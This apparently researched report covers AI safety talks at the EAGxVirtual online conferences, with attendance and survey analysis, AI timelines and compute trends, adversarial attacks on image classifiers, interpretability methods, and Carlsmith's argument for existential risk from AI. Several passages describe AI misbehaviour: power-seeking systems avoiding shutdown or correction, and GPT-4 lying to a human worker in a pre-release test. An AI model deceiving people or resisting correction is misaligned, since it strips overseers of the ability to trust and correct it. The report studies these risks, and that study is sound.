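# AI safety at EAGxVirtual: talks, career advice and what attendees did next

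## The online conference and how its results are measured

EAGxVirtual was a series of online conferences for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Four conferences took place between 2020 and 2024, supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and other programmes for the movement. In 2025 CEA's own staff replaced the series with a similar event, EA Connect. EAGxVirtual's programme covered AI safety (work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI) alongside animal welfare, global health, nuclear risk and biosecurity.

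The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences, where its staff choose the speakers and mostly admit people who already know the movement's ideas well and act on them. Other organisers make those decisions at EAGx conferences, with CEA's help. The name EAGx follows the pattern of TED and TEDx. CEA's web page on conferences, *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, describes the EAGx audience as wider, including people still exploring the ideas. Most EAGx events serve one country or region, but EAGxVirtual served anyone with an internet connection.

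Effective altruists tend to pick causes by asking how much is at stake, how many people already work on the problem and how much difference one more person could make. Many of them think that advanced AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that too few people work on preventing it. CEA expects people to act on such conclusions mainly through their careers and donations, so a conference that covers AI safety is partly a careers event.

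### The editions

| Event | Dates | Attendance | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGxVirtual 2020 | 13–14 June 2020 | 1,424 | 57 |
| EAGxVirtual 2022 | October 2022 | about 900 | 75 |
| EAGxVirtual 2023 | 17–19 November 2023 | more than 1,300 | more than 70 (expected beforehand) |
| EAGxVirtual 2024 | 15–17 November 2024 | more than 1,000 | more than 75 |
| EA Connect 2025 | 5–7 December 2025 | at most 2,630 (more than 3,000 registered) | more than 75 (advertised) |

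The 2020 figures come from a progress update by the Centre for Effective Altruism (2020). The 2022 figures come from *Save the date* (2023), an announcement by EA Anywhere, the online group that hosted the next edition. Sasha Berezhnoi gave the 2023 attendance in *Progress Open Thread* (2023), a discussion thread for participants. The 2024 figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Save the date* (2025).

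More people register than attend. About 1,400 people registered in 2023, according to *Apply now to EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024), and about 1,300 came. The gap matters more for EA Connect, because the figure of 3,000 dates from two weeks before the event. *CEA is growing again*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's review of 2025, reports that 2,630 different people attended that year's virtual events, so EA Connect cannot have drawn more than that. The equivalent count for 2024 was 1,230.

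EAGxVirtual 2020, held in June, was a separate event from EA Global: Virtual, which CEA ran on 21–22 March 2020. CEA planned the March event in a few weeks, as the scale of the pandemic was becoming clear, as an emergency replacement for an in-person conference in San Francisco, and 456 people used its networking app. The June event involved more preparation, and was organised by effective altruism groups in Berlin, Leipzig and Hamburg and the German donation platform effektiv-spenden.org, working with CEA. No EAGxVirtual seems to have taken place in 2021, but people could attend EA Global: London from home that October, and about 630 of its 1,530 attendees did.

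### Whom the organisers wanted to reach

The 2023 organisers mainly wanted people in any country to leave knowing what they could do next to put the movement's ideas into practice. EA Anywhere wrote that many people outside the movement's main hubs are unsure how to take action and do not know whom to ask. Some face a language barrier or travel restrictions, and others have never heard of the opportunities that exist. An online event removes the need for visas and air fares but does less about the other obstacles, which the organisers proposed to tackle with introductions, lists of opportunities and speakers who were working on concrete projects.

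Entry became easier over time. According to *Applications are open for EAGxVirtual 2020* (2020), the organisers asked for a contribution of at least $5, suggested $40, and wanted people who had at least read a few articles or a book. One applicant complained there that the form had about 40 questions, and CEA staff replied that most were optional and meant to gather information about the community. From 2023 the conference was free and no longer required earlier involvement or knowledge. By 2025 anyone could register for EA Connect in about a minute. A standard EA Global ticket, by comparison, cost $500, though people could ask for a cheaper or free one if they needed it.

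### A newcomer's weekend

Someone new to the movement who wanted to attend in November 2024 first filled in an application form, which took 5 to 15 minutes. The organisers intended to accept most applicants. *EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024) estimates another five minutes for registering after acceptance. A week or two before the event, the newcomer got access to Swapcard, an app with the schedule and a profile of every attendee, describing their work, what they would like to discuss and what help they can offer. Attendees could search the profiles, message each other and request one-on-one meetings, which are private conversations that usually last about half an hour.

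Newcomers could get career advice from the first day. In 2023, Friday consisted of introductory sessions and a career fair where organisations met possible recruits. More people attended the fair than anything else that year. A workshop host met someone there who had taught English in China for ten years and was now looking for a way to contribute. The 2024 fair ran from 16:30 to 18:00 UTC, which is late evening in Delhi and around midnight in Jakarta. Many of the organisations also took questions later in the weekend from people who had missed it.

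The talks took place on Saturday and Sunday. In 2023 there were more than 30 hours of them, with recordings for people who were asleep during the live sessions. The conference also had workshops, meetups for people with a shared cause or background, and office hours, in which an expert or an organisation answers questions from anyone who comes. The organisers' thread for the 2024 talks, also titled *EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024), lists more than 20 office hours and more than 25 meetups. Between sessions, people could meet informally in Gather Town, a website that shows a map of rooms. Each visitor moves a small figure around the map, and a video call opens when two figures come close.

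A careers talk has to suit hundreds of listeners, but newcomers can ask their own questions at office hours and spend a whole one-on-one meeting on their degree, savings and doubts. Because newcomers may hesitate to request such a meeting, the 2023 edition had "ambassadors", experienced members of the movement whom attendees could contact, and the 2024 edition had a mentorship programme. One 2023 attendee reported in Berezhnoi's thread that, after hesitating, they wrote to almost everyone who shared a certain affiliation and got more replies, and warmer ones, than expected. A participant in the *Progress Open Thread* (2022) met someone who hoped to build up the movement in the Middle East and North Africa, and was able to put that person in touch with a contact. The code of conduct forbids recording other people without their permission, so such accounts are nearly the only record of the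 private meetings, which makes the personal advice given there the hardest to study.

EA Connect kept these formats but let people who had never been accepted to an earlier conference request meetings only with mentors. These newcomers could still message anyone, and experienced attendees could invite them to talk. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *EA Connect 2025* (2025) lists about 120 mentors and more than 1,500 expected newcomers, with meetings cut to 15 minutes. Each mentor would have had to spend about three hours on calls for every newcomer to get one meeting, and CEA warned that some newcomers would get no meeting.

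### What the surveys measure

CEA surveys attendees after its events. The fullest published wording of its questions is in EA Global (2024), a staff review of an in-person conference near San Francisco in February 2024.

Likelihood to recommend is an attendee's rating, from 0 to 10, of how likely they are to recommend the event to a friend or colleague with similar interests. Attendees also report how many new connections they made. A new connection is someone the attendee would feel comfortable asking for a favour, such as comments on a draft. An old acquaintance counts if the conference made the attendee feel able to ask. Attendees then estimate how many of these connections might be "impactful", for instance by leading to a job or a collaborator.

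The last measure is counterfactual value, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the event. Attendees compare the conference with whatever they would otherwise have done with their time, on a scale from less than a tenth as good to more than ten times as good. Their answers are guesses, because they cannot observe how the alternative would have gone. The ratings also cover how well attendees spent their time rather than how the conference affected their careers.

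Only some attendees fill in the feedback form. For the February 2024 conference, 184 of 820 attendees (22%) had responded when the review appeared, which was below CEA's usual rate. The published gender breakdown for EAGxVirtual 2020 covers 350 people, about a quarter of those who attended. People who enjoyed a conference may be more likely to respond, in which case the averages make the event look better than it was.

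The 2024 review originally said that the metrics "estimate the impact" of events. The staff changed this after agreeing with a reader who objected that nobody can judge a conference's impact before it is over. They now describe the scores as reasonable stand-ins for an event's quality, and put more trust in follow-up surveys, which usually go out three months after the event.

### What goes with a high score

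CEA also wanted to know what explained the recommendation scores, so it gave its survey data from 2016 to 2020 to SEADS (Swiss EA Data Science), a group of effective altruists with experience in data analysis. The group dropped the 2016 and 2017 surveys because their structure differed too much from the later ones. The remaining surveys covered nine conferences, two of which were online (EA Global: Virtual and EAGxVirtual 2020).

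SEADS sorted the questions into three groups: community (such as feeling welcome and the number of new people met), content (the talks) and logistics (such as the food). The analysts then built statistical models to predict each person's recommendation score from their other answers. The models were collections of decision trees. A decision tree splits respondents into groups by their answers, one question at a time, and assigns a prediction to each group. Combining many trees, each fitted to a random resample of the data, gives a steadier result than a single tree. A question ranked as important if the predictions were more accurate with its answers than without them.

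Community questions ranked highest for the in-person events, but content mattered more at EA Global: Virtual in March 2020. SEADS suggested that the talks might have been unusually good or the socialising unusually poor, since a group chat replaced much of the face-to-face contact. In June, EAGxVirtual added an icebreaker session and more chat moderators, and community questions ranked highest again. This fits what CEA staff have heard from attendees, who consistently name one-on-one meetings and new connections as the most valuable part of an event. That is a problem for the online format, because the 2020 online events produced fewer new connections than in-person ones.

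The pattern is real but weak. In the three sets of in-person data for which SEADS published figures, the models explained between 13% and 21% of the variation in recommendation scores, leaving most of it unexplained. Average scores for the nine conferences ranged only from 7.82 to 8.63, while individual answers at any one conference varied much more. The results also depended on the measure used. When SEADS predicted overall satisfaction instead, content and logistics became stronger predictors, and community questions fell to a distant third at the three EAGx conferences of 2019.

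SEADS wrote that its models show only a correlation between feeling welcome and scoring the conference highly. A commenter wanted that warning nearer the top, thinking it likely that the influence runs the other way or through some other channel. Someone who is having a good weekend, for example, may well feel more welcome as a result. One result supports the commenter. At EA Global: San Francisco 2019, the only event where CEA asked how strongly people would recommend effective altruism in general, the answers tracked their scores for the conference well. A person who already likes the movement could easily feel at home, meet more people and recommend the event, all for that reason. The link with feeling welcome is still a sensible hint for organisers deciding where to put extra time, though for EAGxVirtual itself it rests on one survey, from 2020.

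None of these measures counts people who moved into AI safety. A recommendation score doesn't identify a subject area. Five new connections are recorded the same way whether the attendee met machine learning researchers or chicken welfare campaigners, and calling a connection "impactful" is a forecast made within days of the meeting. The 2020 finding that half of respondents had made a minor change of plan doesn't specify what they changed or in which direction. To count moves into the field, CEA would need to know what people intended before the conference, what work they were doing a year or more later, and how likely they would have been to do that work without the conference.

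The Centre for Effective Altruism's leaders wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), its report on the previous year, that they still needed better monitoring and evaluation. Rory Fenton, who joined in January 2026 to lead that work, told a reader the following month that measuring effects on careers and donations was a top priority, but that for now he was "still in learning mode".

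## 2020: talks on when human-level AI might arrive and on making machine learning safe

Whether someone should train for a career in AI safety depends partly on how soon AI could become dangerous. In *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal asked whether the chance of AI reaching human level within 20 years was below 5%. Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive and what effects it might have.

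If the chance was that low, she thought, fewer altruistic people with technical skills should go into machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and safety researchers should prefer foundational work. The effective altruism movement could recruit broadly instead of looking for people who could have an impact immediately, and it would have more time for slow projects such as reforming institutions. She also worried that effective altruists would lose credibility if they kept predicting human-level AI and it did not come, though she was not sure how real this problem was.

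Bergal examined three reasons people give for thinking human-level AI is far off: experts disagree that it is near, computing power will run out first, and current methods are not good enough. She chose them because they interested her, and she did not claim they were representative.

### What the experts' answers imply

The 2016 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers for the probability of human-level AI by various dates. They put the chance within 20 years above 5%, but their answers varied greatly with the wording of the question. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that half the respondents gave a year for a fixed probability, while the other half gave a probability for a fixed year. Respondents also thought it unlikely that all jobs would be automated within 50 years, which is hard to reconcile with their forecasts for machines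 that could do every task. Bergal concluded that such surveys deserve little weight.

She was more interested in a different kind of question. The economist Robin Hanson had asked roughly 15 experts how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past 20 years. If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same speed, the whole distance takes T/f years, so T/f − T years remain. An answer of 5% over 20 years gives 400 years in total, with 380 still to go.

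Bergal told the audience that Hanson's experts answered in the 5–10% range, which put human-level AI 300 to 400 years away. That is right for a 5% answer, but a 10% answer puts it only 180 years away. Her figure seems to come from the median answer. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, of which she was the main author, gives a median of 372 years from 2020, exactly what a 5% answer from 2012 implies after subtracting the eight years in between.

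| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The talk's figure of about 140 years for experienced researchers also needs care, because it is the median of just eight people's answers, and one or two different answers could have moved it by decades. Bergal said that these researchers had answered in the 20% or 30% range. For someone with exactly 20 years in a subfield, an answer of 20% in 2016 implies 76 years from 2020, and 30% implies about 43. Longer careers give higher figures, so 40 years and an answer of 20% implies 156. The 140-year median and the range Bergal gave can therefore both be true.

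Hanson's experts differed even more widely. In AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), Wendy Hall estimated that computer-assisted training had come 1% of the way to human level, which implies nearly 2,000 more years. Claire Cardie's estimate of 20% for natural language processing implies 80. Two others thought that their subfield, constraint satisfaction, had already passed human level. Taking the median assumes that human-level AI arrives when the typical subfield reaches human level, but a few subfields may matter much more than the rest. Language turned out to be one of them, and Cardie had seen unusually fast progress there.

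Bergal thought that the surveys could be reconciled. AI had made little progress for much of the previous 20 years and a lot in the last few, so veterans were averaging over a slow period that newer researchers had missed. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. Extrapolating from the last five years gives a much earlier date for human-level AI than extrapolating from the last 20, and she could not tell from the surveys which period was the better guide.

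### The compute example

OpenAI had found that the compute, or processing power, used in the largest training experiments grew exponentially from 2012 to 2018. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives the total increase as 300,000-fold in six years. Bergal put the rate at 11.5 times a year and asked how long that growth could last.

Better chips explained only a small part of the growth. She estimated that an individual chip's computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.2 a year from 2012 to 2016, and by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year after companies began designing hardware for deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Most of the growth came from higher spending. Researchers typically trained on one to eight graphics processors (GPUs) between 2012 and 2016, and by about 2018 they were using hundreds at once.

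The largest experiment of 2018 cost an estimated $10 million. Bergal set the limit at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, which might be possible if governments became seriously interested. That is 20,000 times as much, and spending that grew 11.5 times a year would reach it in ln(20,000)/ln(11.5) years, or about 4.1. The largest experiment would cost $115 million in 2019, $1.3 billion in 2020, $15 billion in 2021 and $175 billion in 2022.

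From then on, only cheaper computing could keep the trend going. Computing power per dollar would have to grow 11.5-fold a year, but the best recent rate was threefold. At that rate, compute would have grown 9-fold after two years at the ceiling, instead of 132-fold. Even if computing power per dollar had grown threefold a year since 2018, spending would still have had to grow 3.8-fold a year to keep up the trend, and would have reached $200 billion in 2025. Bergal also expected the gains from specialised chips to end, because designers can rearrange a chip to suit one task only so many times.

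OpenAI had been less worried about cost, arguing that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits were far away. But if costs grew 11.5-fold each year, a $10 million experiment would cost $1 trillion in less than five years.

Bergal's best guess was that compute growth would slow. She did not know whether AI progress would slow too, because better algorithms might compensate. She called compute the defining question for forecasting.

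### Doubts about the methods

The third reason comes in two versions. The first is that neural networks cannot reach human level, however hard people try. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list that Bergal and Robert Long contributed to, collects the published arguments. Gary Marcus, for example, argued that intelligence relies on innate knowledge that nobody knows how to build into a network, and that deep learning needs more data than people can supply. Other critics doubted that networks could learn cause and effect, or combine familiar concepts in systematic new ways. Bergal said she lacked the expertise to judge these claims, but that the evidence did not yet show that any of the obstacles were fundamental.

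In the other version, the methods could work but investors give up first. Self-driving cars had taken much longer than people expected. If most human tasks are that hard to automate, companies will automate the few easy ones and then funding will run out. Bergal thought that human-level AI could come soon if developers can build something general first and then apply it to many jobs, but that it is a long way off if they have to automate jobs one at a time.

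She did not answer the 5% question. She said her views on it "vary wildly as I collect new evidence", and she did not think any of the three reasons had settled it.

The audience asked Bergal whether donors should hold off on funding AI safety organisations. She said no, because work that looks plausibly good is worth supporting and helps to guide later work. On policy, she thought short timelines would make it important to have people in place already, because governments move slowly. She said she had barely thought about how timelines affect work on preventing astronomical suffering, and told listeners not to take her views on Chinese and American AI talent too seriously.

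Some of her answers described evidence that people could look for later. If AI advances without sudden jumps and will reach human level within 20 years, people should see steep exponential growth along the way, for instance in AI's economic value. She would watch investment and the number of students starting machine learning PhDs for signs of a collapse in the field. Evidence that deep learning could overcome its supposed theoretical limits would make her expect human-level AI sooner.

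### The talk against the record

Compute growth had already slowed when Bergal spoke. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, against about ten in the three years before. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) also concluded that the earlier rate could not last. Growth then resumed at a lower rate, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts at a factor of 5 a year since 2020 for frontier language models. Over six years, that rate multiplies compute by about 16,000, whereas a factor of 11.5 a year would have multiplied it by 2.3 million.

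Her account of what drives the growth has also held up well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which is at the bottom of Bergal's range. Together, these figures imply that training compute grows by a factor of about 5.2 a year, and higher spending still accounts for most of that growth.

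Bergal was too cautious about how much money would be available and who would provide it. Companies passed her ceiling of 1% of GDP without waiting for governments to pay. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020, more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026. Not all of that is for AI. But *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that US investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024, and that increase alone exceeds Bergal's ceiling.

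But no single training run has come near $200 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million to train. If that cost grew 3.5 times a year, it would reach $200 billion around 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same date for the hardware cost of the largest AI supercomputer. Bergal's argument about a ceiling therefore still applies, but about eight years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes a version of this argument. Leading developers can keep growing quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. After that, growth of 4 times a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

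Progress did not slow even though compute growth did. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. After that, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

The doubts about methods have held up least well. The AI Impacts list cites open-ended question answering as a task that researchers had failed to solve for decades, and people now use language models for it every day. Reasoning models are still neural networks, trained partly by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), and the list included both techniques among the "current methods" of the time. Investment also continued. Developers built general language models first and then sold them for many kinds of work, the order that Bergal associated with an early arrival.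 Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is the kind of steep growth in economic value she had told the audience to look for.

Experts have moved in the same direction, though less dramatically. The 2016 respondents' median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2056. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports the 2047 date from a later AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, who answered in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Bergal had said she would welcome frequent surveys of this kind, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a series that has been running since June 2025. Her 20 years do not end until 2040, but an answer below 5% is much harder to defend now than it was in 2020.

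### Qin on specifications

In *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*, Chongli Qin, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, discussed faults in existing systems. Qin began with an image classifier that correctly recognised a panda. After researchers changed the picture too slightly for a person to notice, the classifier was almost 100% confident that it showed a gibbon. An attacker can design the change to produce any label, such as a bird or a vehicle, which could be catastrophic in a self-driving car.

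Qin's remedy was to train models to meet specifications. A specification is a property that a system must have whether or not its training data would teach it. She gave several examples:

- An image classifier should give the same answer after an imperceptible change to the picture.
- A model that predicts physical motion should obey the laws of physics.
- The colour of a handwritten digit should not affect which digit the classifier reads.
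- A model trained on sensitive data should maintain differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from it about one person.

The usual way to enforce the first of these is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network until it labels a picture of a cat as a cat. Adversarial training adds a search for the tiny change to the picture that most reduces the probability of "cat", since nobody could try every possible change. The network is then trained on the altered picture, still labelled as a cat, and the process repeats.

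A toy example with invented numbers shows why small changes to a picture can affect a classifier much more when an attacker chooses them than when they are random. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and the classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat", and this picture scores +0.5. An attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.01. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01. But an attacker who darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one can lower the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The score falls to −0.5, so the classifier no longer labels the picture "cat".

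The same sum can also prove that a picture is safe from attack. No permitted change can move the total by more than 1, so a picture that scores +1.2 is safe from every attack of that size. Researchers call this verification, and it is much harder for a deep network, whose layers don't reduce to one sum. Qin described verified machine learning as part of her research, but her talk was about training. When someone asked whether an attacker could still defeat an adversarially trained network, she replied that developers have to test against stronger attackers than the one they used in training.

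Qin then extended the method from invisible changes to visible ones that should not matter. For a smile classifier, the method searches for the worst change in skin tone instead of pixels, using a second model that generates realistic variations of a face. This cut the gap in accuracy between two groups with different skin tones from 33% to 3.8%.

Qin acknowledged that no classifier yet withstood small perturbations completely, and that the problem gets harder as specifications get more complex. Somebody also has to choose the specifications. For fairness, she said her team would take a definition from people who knew the subject better and then try to satisfy it. Developers cannot know before release that they have tested enough, so she recommended starting with a small deployment, adding specifications for whatever went wrong, and then trying a slightly larger one.

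That approach works best when failures are visible and reversible, but people who fear losing control of advanced AI are concerned about failures that are hidden or irreversible. A listener asked how she weighed long-term risks against nearer ones. She considered the long-term risks equally important but had less of a professional opinion on them: "Thinking much longer term, my imagination fails me." Someone hoping to enter the field could learn from her what a well-defined technical problem looks like, but not whether solving it would help with systems far more capable than an image classifier.

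In a five-minute talk in the *EAGxVirtual 2020 lightning talks*, Michael Aird introduced a public database of estimates of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential), including risk from AI. The database was meant to keep people choosing careers or donations from relying too heavily on one informal 2008 survey of about 15 people.

### How the conference compared with in-person events

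Attendees gave EAGxVirtual an average recommendation score of 8.44 out of 10. SEADS compiled scores of 8.51 for EA Global: London 2019 and 7.82 for the hurried online conference of March 2020. The 0.07 difference from London could easily be chance, since each of the two events had roughly 350 respondents, but the improvement since March is unlikely to be. Opinions were more divided at EAGxVirtual than in London, with a standard deviation of 1.84 against 1.45.

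More than a third of respondents told the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that they had changed their mind about something. CEA staff said the conference had done much better at this than earlier events, particularly among first-time attendees. Newcomers have more to learn about the movement, so some of the difference may come from who attended rather than the talks.

Personal contact was weaker than at EA Global: London 2019. A smaller share of attendees made important connections, although staff saw little difference in the share who made at least one. CEA's clearest figures on new connections come from the March event, where attendees made 4.4 on average, compared with 9.6 in London. In June, 1,389 people used the networking app and held 2,495 meetings, about 3.6 each, and attendees watched roughly two hours of talks per person. A reader of CEA's charts noticed that first-timers made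 fewer connections than returning attendees, and wondered whether they had booked fewer meetings or were more interested in the talks.

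## 2022 and 2023: introductions to AI risk, interpretability research and career advice

EAGxVirtual returned in October 2022. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EAGxVirtual 2022* (2022), entry was free and the organisers wanted people who already knew the main ideas of effective altruism, for instance from an introductory course or a book. But Tristan Williams met an attendee who had first heard of the movement that month and had read only a few articles.

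For such people the programme included a talk called "Will AI be an Existential Risk: An Intro to AI Safety Risk Arguments". Only one attendee wrote about it in Berezhnoi's 2022 discussion thread, passing on a comment from the live chat without naming the speaker or describing the argument. In March 2022 Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presented a well-known version of the argument, which he called the basic case for worrying about existential risk from AI. This section uses his talk in place of the October one, whose speaker may have argued differently.

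### The case for worrying about AI

In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith first argued in broad terms that humans dominate the planet because they can reason, plan and act on their plans, so it is dangerous to build something that does these things much better. Carlsmith then gave a more precise argument with six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and Carlsmith gave each a probability in the written report behind the talk.

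| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make and carry out plans and outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as science and persuasion | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
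| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss of control will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The third and fourth premises depend on the claim that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. A system whose goal differs slightly from what its developers intended therefore has a reason to acquire them and to avoid being switched off or corrected, even if it isn't hostile to people.

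Critics can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion. Someone might agree that misaligned systems will cause damage but expect people to notice early failures and fix them before they lose control, which would lower the fifth probability. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% doubles the total to about 10%. Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if some of the six premises were false.

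### Is aligning AI like aligning people?

An attendee who posted as Alex_Z quoted from memory a live chat comment that aligning AI with humans is no different from aligning humans with each other, and that people need to get better at both. Alex_Z called the comment profound and wondered whether a wider field would turn up ideas that AI researchers had missed.

The comparison fits part of the problem. An employer who can't observe an employee's motives has to reward measurable results, and some employees will learn to produce good measurements instead of good work. Developers who reward an AI system for answers that people rate highly run the same risk. In both cases someone also has to decide whose wishes count. Economists and lawyers have long studied contracts, audits and divided powers, and some of what they know should carry over.

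It fails where human arrangements depend on human limits. A dishonest employee needs colleagues, gets tired, fears prison and usually shares some ordinary moral feelings with other people. An AI system might have none of these limits, and its owner can run thousands of copies. Laws and contracts work partly because no single person can overpower everybody else, which may not hold for AI systems if Carlsmith's fifth premise is right.

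The comparison also misses an advantage that developers have. They can run the same system through a test a thousand times and read every number inside it, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. The main AI talk of the 2023 conference was about how to use this advantage.

### Nanda on reading a network's algorithms

In *EAGxVirtual*, Berezhnoi (2023) announced five headline speakers. Neel Nanda, a research engineer at DeepMind, was the only one speaking on AI. The philosopher Peter Singer spoke on the most pressing moral issues, Bruce Friedrich on alternatives to animal protein, Carl Robichaud on nuclear weapons and Olga Kikou on ending the use of cages on European farms. Berezhnoi promised many more talks and workshops but named no others about AI. In 2022, the only AI talk attendees mentioned was the introduction. They also mentioned sessions on founding charities, writing, mental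 health, alternative proteins and nuclear war.

Nanda's talk was *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a title he had already used for a talk at Google in June (Nanda, 2023). He gave a similar overview of the field, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, at EA Global: London that year. This report uses the London transcript to describe the November talk, which may have used different examples.

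Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a neural network has learned. Training produces these algorithms by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and the result is hard to read. Nanda compared the task to recovering source code from a compiled program, and said most machine learning researchers would consider the attempt doomed.

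He was trying because people can't tell from a system's outputs whether it is honest or just says what they want to hear. In a test before its release, OpenAI's GPT-4 had lied to a human worker to get help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Nanda asked the London audience to imagine that a company had kept a human-level AI in the laboratory and that it had behaved well in every test. He did not know what the company should do next, but never releasing it seemed unreasonable to him because somebody less careful would eventually release another. If researchers could check whether the system was deceiving them, the company would have better evidence for its decision.

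### A worked example: addition on a clock

To show that such work is possible, Nanda described a small network he had trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This resembles adding hours on a clock, where 10 plus 5 makes 3. The network trained on a third of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

At first it memorised those sums and failed on the rest. After much more training on the same examples, it abruptly began getting the others right. Researchers call this "grokking", and Nanda wanted to know why it happened.

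He first looked at the embedding, which turns each input number into a list of numbers for the rest of the network. The lists had a repeating, circular pattern. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into sine and cosine waves, showed that the network used only a few frequencies. From there he worked out the algorithm, which treats each number as a rotation around a circle.

Suppose we want to add 100 and 50 modulo 113. On a circle divided into 113 steps, each step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is a turn of 318.6 degrees and 50 is a turn of 159.3. Together they make 477.9 degrees. A full circle returns to the start, which leaves 117.9 degrees, or 37 steps. This is the remainder when 150 is divided by 113, found without doing the division.

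The network combines the two turns with a standard identity, where w is the size of one step:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With steps of 3.19 degrees, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. Using several frequencies solves this. If a second wave turns 20 times as fast, the right answer scores 2 in total and the best wrong one scores 1.87. (The factor of 20 is only an illustration.)

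Nanda tested the explanation by deleting the parts of the network that should not matter if the explanation was right, and found that this could improve performance. He also followed the algorithm through training. It formed gradually during the long period when the test results looked flat, and the results jumped only once the algorithm was good enough for the network to drop its memorised answers.

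Nanda recommended problems of this kind to beginners: train a small network on a simple mathematical task and find out how it does it.

### From toy networks to language models

Larger models are messier because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, not to one thing each as researchers had hoped. Nanda showed one that reacted to pictures of poetry and also to dice and playing cards. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Nanda and Wes Gurnee had found neurons that were each mediocre at detecting the phrase "Social Security", but about three of them added together detected it very well. Nanda considered superposition one of the field's most important open problems.

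He also described a way to find where a model stores a fact. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the Colosseum run with one layer's internal values copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that layer carries the information about the landmark. The two sentences are otherwise the same, so the effects of grammar and other shared features cancel out.

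Deleting a component and watching for damage is less reliable, because a component can look unimportant when it isn't. When researchers studied how the small language model GPT-2 works out that "John gave the bag to" should end with "Mary", they deleted important components and found that later ones changed their behaviour to compensate. Nanda wanted someone to find out how this backup works. He thought the field had about five well-understood examples of such mechanisms in language models and needed at least 20.

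### What Nanda and his colleagues concluded later

Much of this was still unsolved two years later. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, reviewed the field in a paper also titled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They reported progress but wrote that the field must solve many open problems before it can deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits. Researchers still needed better methods and a clearer idea of how to use them for particular goals.

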